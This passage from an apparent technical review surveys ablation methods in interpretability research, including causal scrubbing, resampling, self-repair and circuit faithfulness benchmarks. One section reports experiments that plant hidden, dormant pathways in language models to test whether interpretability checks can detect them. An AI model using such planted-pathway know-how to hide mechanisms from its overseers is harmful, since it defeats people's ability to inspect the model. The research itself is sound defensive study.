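*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defends resampling despite such results. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, rather than that the network would work equally well without it. Resampling tests this claim directly, because it preserves the usual distribution of the activations and breaks only their connection with the current input. Zero and mean ablation instead test a slightly different model.

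The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If a component carries no relevant information, resampling it from the same task should usually have little effect, so resampling suits Redwood Research's question. Li and Janson want to measure how much a component contributes when it matters, and in that case the error added by inserting a wrong value inflates the result.

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from single components to a complete hypothesis about how a network performs a task. Suppose that a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher believes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two answers, and component C is irrelevant. The hypothesis then permits certain replacements:

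- The activation of A on (5, 6, 7) can be swapped for its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both.
- The activation of B can't be swapped between these two inputs, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not.
- The activation of C can come from any input.

The algorithm works back from the output towards the input. At each step it picks a random replacement from those the hypothesis permits, and it makes all the replacements in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change. Redwood Research reports the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

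Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Hypotheses that specified only part of the mechanism recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and the most detailed one recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more ways to fail. Redwood Research also tested the method on induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%. A revised account that allowed information to flow along several more paths recovered 86%.

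The induction result shows that causal scrubbing can reject an account that omits a dependence the model needs, but it can't reject every false account. If two features always agree in the dataset, as x1 and x2 do in the two-model example, a hypothesis that confuses them will pass. A hypothesis may also pass if it leaves out a component that only hurts performance on the chosen data, such as one that suppresses a rule of thumb where the rule works. Scrubbing that component can improve the score and make the incomplete account look complete.

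Some hypotheses are impossible to test this way because the method needs another input with exactly the same value of the relevant feature. A dataset of ordinary text may contain only one example with a particular name in three particular positions. The scores are also hard to interpret. One of the method's authors later commented that they did not really know what results like 20% or 50% meant.

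### Real values in combinations that never occur

The test of the most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run. Each activation came from a real input but, as with spliced features, no single input would have produced all of them.

Suppose the outputs of two attention heads, x1 and x2, are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, and the later layers compute either f = x1 or g = 4·x1 − 3·x2. Resampling the first head is the same calculation as permutation importance, so the error is 0.5 for f and 8 for g. Optimal ablation fixes the first head at 1/2, which halves these errors to 0.25 and 4, but the head still appears 16 times as important in g as in f. Any ablation that leaves the second head at its original value produces this mismatch.

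Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such mismatches are almost unavoidable. Suppose the real states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0), so that (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 times as far from the centre as the farthest real state. Mixing values in this way can produce a state outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes, because only in such a box can each neuron take any of its values whatever the other's value is.

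The mismatch is worse when the inputs differ more. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little harm on a task whose prompts all share one template, such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18". They found relatively large harm on indirect object identification, where the prompts have different structures and a name in one can fall at the same position as padding in another.

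Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse how the measured effect of a component depends on the rest of the network. Researchers often compare a clean prompt with a corrupted version of it. They can insert a component's corrupted activation into the clean run, or its clean activation into the corrupted run. If Y(r, m) is the output when the rest of the network is in state r and the component is in state m, the two measured effects differ by

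Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

This difference is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. For example, suppose the later layers multiply the component's value by a value that bypasses it, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting the component in the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the component looks essential, but restoring it in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, so it looks irrelevant.

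Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction vanishes if the later layers are linear over the relevant range. Otherwise it can be as large as the change in the component times the change in the rest of the network times a measure of how sharply the later layers curve. In GPT-2 small, the two tests ranked attention heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With more heavily altered prompts for indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. An interaction is not necessarily an error, since the multiplication in the example needs both values. But a researcher who reports one number per component should say which test produced it.

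### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

Grant and colleagues also found states outside the natural distribution in three common kinds of experiment on trained models. They classify these departures as "harmless" or "pernicious". A departure is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the later layers, and pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs.

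Their example is a small network that classifies four-number states (h1, h2, h3, h4) as A or B. The real states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of the network's three hidden neurons computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it outputs zero for all four states. A common way to test what separates two classes is to add the difference between their averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a state of class B. This changes the first B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. The experiment seems to confirm an account of how the network recognises class A. But the only neuron active for the changed state is the one that outputs zero for every real state, so the network doesn't use it to recognise real members of class A.

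This misleads anyone trying to explain how the network normally works, but someone who only wants to steer its output has still succeeded.

One possible safeguard is to measure how far a replaced activation lies from the usual ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags activations that are unusually far from the average, allowing for correlations. It then labels a flagged activation "pernicious" if the replacement substantially changed the output. This rule can't distinguish a large effect through the model's normal mechanism from one through a hidden pathway.

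Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The added units respond only when a signal exceeds its highest value on any of the test prompts, so the models' answers to those prompts stay the same. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions meant to change an answer, such as from "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They then switched off the planted units to find which successful interventions had depended on them.

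Distance from the natural activations was a poor way to identify misleading interventions. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a success that relied on a planted pathway above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading interventions were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small shift change the decision, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

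Liu and Chen got better results by checking the later layers. They reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its natural range, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. A version that also corrects unusual combinations helped only in some models and tasks.

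Liu and Chen also tested distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space that changes the answer as predicted. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when these visibly affected individual neurons. They did not test optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to preserve the original output instead of changing it. Their result is still a reason to check Li and Janson's assumption that dormant mechanisms are rare.

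Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in the unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when they barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. On a grammar task, 49 of its 154 successful interventions then depended heavily on such neurons. The unmodified models have no planted pathways, so nobody can confirm that these interventions used the wrong mechanism.

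The same check detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unnatural combinations of ordinary values. The low figures for unmodified models therefore provide almost no evidence about such combinations, which are the main risk of resampling.

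## How the choice of ablation changes findings about circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's performance on the task remains. This often replaces most of the network's activations at once, so the result can depend heavily on the replacement values.

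### The recovered share

In indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, a common measure of performance is the model's margin, the difference between its logits for the right and the wrong name. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token.) Let M be the full model's logits and F the logits after ablating everything outside the circuit. The share of performance that the circuit recovers is then

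(F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect) × 100%.

A circuit with the same margin as the full model scores 100%, and one that ranks the wrong name higher has a negative score. The score can exceed 100% because some components reduce the margin. Suppose the circuit adds 3 to the margin and the rest of the network subtracts 1. The full model's margin is 2 and the circuit's is 3, so the circuit scores 150%, which is as far from the full model's behaviour as 50% would be.

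### One circuit with many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same. The studies differed in how finely they divided the network, which token positions they ablated and what values they inserted. Some ablated nodes (whole components), others edges (connections between two components) or longer paths. Some removed information from a normal run, while others restored it to a corrupted one. Some ablated the circuit itself instead of the rest of the network.

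Miller and colleagues then retested the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported a score of 87%. They had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves extra connections between the circuit's heads intact. They replaced the ablated values with averages over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

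| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Insert resampled values instead of means | Lower, though statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at all token positions instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the margins | Much higher |

The test that best matches the circuit's description ablates edges at specific token positions, and its median score was well over 100%.

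The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average margin. But if each prompt is scored separately, the circuit recovers 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can arise when the full model rates the right name only slightly above the wrong one, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

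Distinguishing token positions raised the score of the indirect-object circuit but lowered the score of one that completes Python documentation, so researchers can't simply correct for these effects.

A third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because the inserted activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Li and Janson call this kind of effect spoofing.

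### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a correct circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. They therefore don't recommend one ablation for every purpose. Zero ablation removes both the information that varies between prompts and the information that is the same for every prompt, while mean ablation and resampling remove only what varies. Zero ablation is therefore suited to finding a circuit that includes the mechanism for deciding that a name should come next, while mean ablation is suited to finding the mechanism that picks the right name once a name is due.

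The choice of ablation can change which edges a circuit must include. For example, one tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so the circuit doesn't need the edge, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include it.

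An earlier comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, although the algorithms relied on resampling. None fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the standard and made all three algorithms operate on edges, every one recovered it perfectly.

This argument explains the differences between zero ablation and the other two methods better than the rest of the variation in scores. Mean ablation and resampling both remove what varies between prompts, yet they give different scores. Calculating the mean from seven prompts instead of 100 doesn't change the task either. A score can therefore partly reflect the method even when the task is precisely defined.

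### One head under zero and mean ablation

A small experiment from 2026 shows how a finding can depend on the choice of ablation. A researcher working alone trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activations as combinations of learned features, on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find which attention head caused this response, the researcher ablated the heads of that layer one at a time on 2,000 sequences containing a repeated token.

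Setting the output of head 3 to zero lowered the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a simple circuit of one head and one feature. But replacing the output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, and no head changed the activation by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

The researcher argues that zero ablation had unpredictable effects because no head's output was exactly zero during training. But the feature might also depend on a constant part of the head's output, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. Mean ablation may also have removed too little. The mean came from the same sequences, which all contained a repeat, so it could have preserved some of the signal that a repeat had occurred.

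The experiment covered one layer of one model, the percentages come from a single run, and the researcher did not try resampling. The two methods also agreed in another case, where ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30% with each.

### Self-repair

An ablation can also change what the remaining components do. When they make up for the loss, researchers call it self-repair. In the indirect-object circuit, three "name mover" heads help write the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

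Someone who ablated only the name movers might therefore conclude that they provide about a tenth of the margin. Refitting underestimates the importance of duplicate features for a similar reason. A backup head can be harder to find than a duplicate feature because it may do nothing until the other heads fail. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

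One method for finding backup heads measures the effect of ablating each head, first with the name mover heads present and then with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.941 at identifying the known backup heads. The best attribution method that used only the intact network scored 0.665.

Some self-repair happens without backup heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in this circuit to two "negative" heads, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have predicted. When the name movers are ablated, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's score by less.

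Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) resampled individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Other components partly compensated for many of the heads in later layers, but the ablations still had a small, noticeable effect.

A backup head that never acts in normal use arguably doesn't belong in an explanation of the model's normal predictions. But someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to account for it, because removing only the active heads may leave the behaviour almost intact.

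### Ablations that cancel out

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. A circuit test can also make an incomplete circuit look complete, if the errors from ablating the other components cancel out. Suppose the circuit is a single component, A, which adds 2 to the output. Outside the circuit, B adds 5 and C subtracts 5, so the full model's output is also 2.

| Components set to zero | Output | Recovered share |
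|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% |
| B | −3 | −150% |
| C | 7 | 350% |
| B and C | 2 | 100% |

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it runs only the last case and gives A a perfect score. A large network has a vast number of possible circuits, so an algorithm that searches for the smallest one with a good score may well find one where the ablated components matter but their effects cancel.

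Researchers who study how to split networks into simpler parts have proposed a stricter test. They ablate random subsets of the components outside the circuit, or use an optimiser to search for the subset whose ablation does the most damage. If the components outside the circuit are irrelevant, ablating any combination of them should be harmless.

The score for random subsets has to measure the error in each run before averaging. In the example, the average output over the four cases is still 2, so averaging the outputs first would hide the errors, which average 2.5 in size and reach 5 in the worst case.

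The worst-case test can be too strict. If B and C cancel on every real input, the network never produces one without the other, so the circuit fails only because the test creates an off-manifold state. A single unrealistic input can rule out a sufficient reason in the same way. The optimiser can also exploit random noise, so the researchers make it use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs.

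A circuit that passes the average-case test but fails the worst-case test may still predict the model's usual behaviour well. The failure is evidence against the stronger claim that nothing outside the circuit matters. Miller and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a circuit's performance both on average across prompts and on its worst prompt.

### The MIB benchmark

Researchers can make circuit-finding methods easier to compare by agreeing on one ablation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual ablation in all the circuit tests of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Each prompt has a fixed second prompt, such as the same multiple-choice question with the answers in a different order, which supplies the replacement activations. They prefer this method because each component then takes only values that it produces on some actual input, though the combination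 of values across components may still never occur.

MIB's faithfulness score compares the circuit C with the full network N and with the network after ablating everything, written ∅:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the difference between the logits of the original prompt's answer and its partner's. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and summarises the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the curve of f, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best. A circuit that recovers 150% therefore improves the CPR and worsens the CMD.

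The table gives some of the results. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit, and the first column gives each method's score for identifying that circuit's edges, where 1 is perfect. The other columns give CMD scores.

| Method, and ablation used to find the circuit | Known circuit (higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
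|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, counterfactual | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations, counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, counterfactual | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

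Exact patching ablates each edge in turn to measure its effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once from gradients, and its two IG versions average the gradients at several points between the prompt and its partner. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across all the tasks by both CMD and CPR. Exact patching was often worse than the approximations, perhaps because it was too slow to run on as many examples. It also misses the joint effects of several edges, as EAP does.

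Circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored higher than those found with mean or optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to test circuits. Explainers have the same advantage in deletion tests that replace deleted features the same way they do. On the known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on an ablation, EAP did slightly better with mean or optimal values. The differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that counterfactual ablation scored higher partly because the test used the same ablation.

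Later methods have improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit-finding methods entered by three teams. Combining the scores of several methods worked well, as did dropping edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Many CPR scores were far above 1, including 2.43 for the best entry on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. Such circuits give the right answer a much larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does.

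*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) finds that this kind of overshoot accounts for most of the lead in CPR that a newer method, Matryoshka Attribution, has on MIB. In the paper's own faithfulness tests, Matryoshka Attribution had the best CPR and the worst CMD. The paper introduces a rival method, but its objection follows from how CPR works. CPR is suited to finding components that help with a task, while CMD is better for understanding how the whole model behaves.

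### Which conclusions survive a change of ablation

No general figure exists for how often a finding about circuits holds when the type of ablation changes. In the results from 2026, findings from ablating a circuit itself seem more stable than those from ablating everything outside it.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five models, using both zero and mean ablation. For circuits made of attention heads and blocks of neurons, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they had found the circuits.

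Li and Subramani's main conclusion also held with both zero and mean ablation. When they used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and blocks, ablating a task's own circuit did barely more harm than ablating another task's. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with zero ablation and 1.6 with mean ablation. The choice of circuit-finding method made more difference, since the circuits that two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components. They did not repeat these tests with resampling.

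*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested selected heads in two Llama models, both by removing them and by keeping only those heads. When zero ablation replaced mean ablation, removing the selected heads still did the most damage on average, but keeping only them gave less consistent results. In the larger model, a comparison set labelled "near-zero" scored higher than the selected heads when kept alone (69.9 against 64.0), although removing it did much less damage.

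*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports bigger changes when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It used counterfactual ablation to test circuits for completing Python documentation, then switched to mean ablation. Two circuits scored 0.00 after the switch, while a third still scored 0.92. Circuits that withstood such changes in ablation method generally kept most of the network, which is consistent with sensitivity growing with the number of ablated edges.

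Small differences between circuits are especially hard to interpret because they can depend on the ablation method. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to test whether the models copy rare and common words differently. Some edges appeared only in the circuits for one range of word frequencies. Under resampling, adding these edges raised accuracy on that range by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than on the others. This advantage was at most 1.2 points under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling.

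That conclusion is uncertain because zero ablation reduced the larger models' performance almost to chance, which left little room for any difference to appear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was 5 to 7 points, which was larger than under resampling but too noisy to distinguish from zero.

The choice between nodes and edges mattered far more. Bayat Makou and colleagues first kept only the edges shared by all the conditions, then added every other outgoing edge of the same components. This raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points across models. In the indirect-object circuit, by contrast, extra edges had lowered the score, presumably because some of them worked against the correct name.
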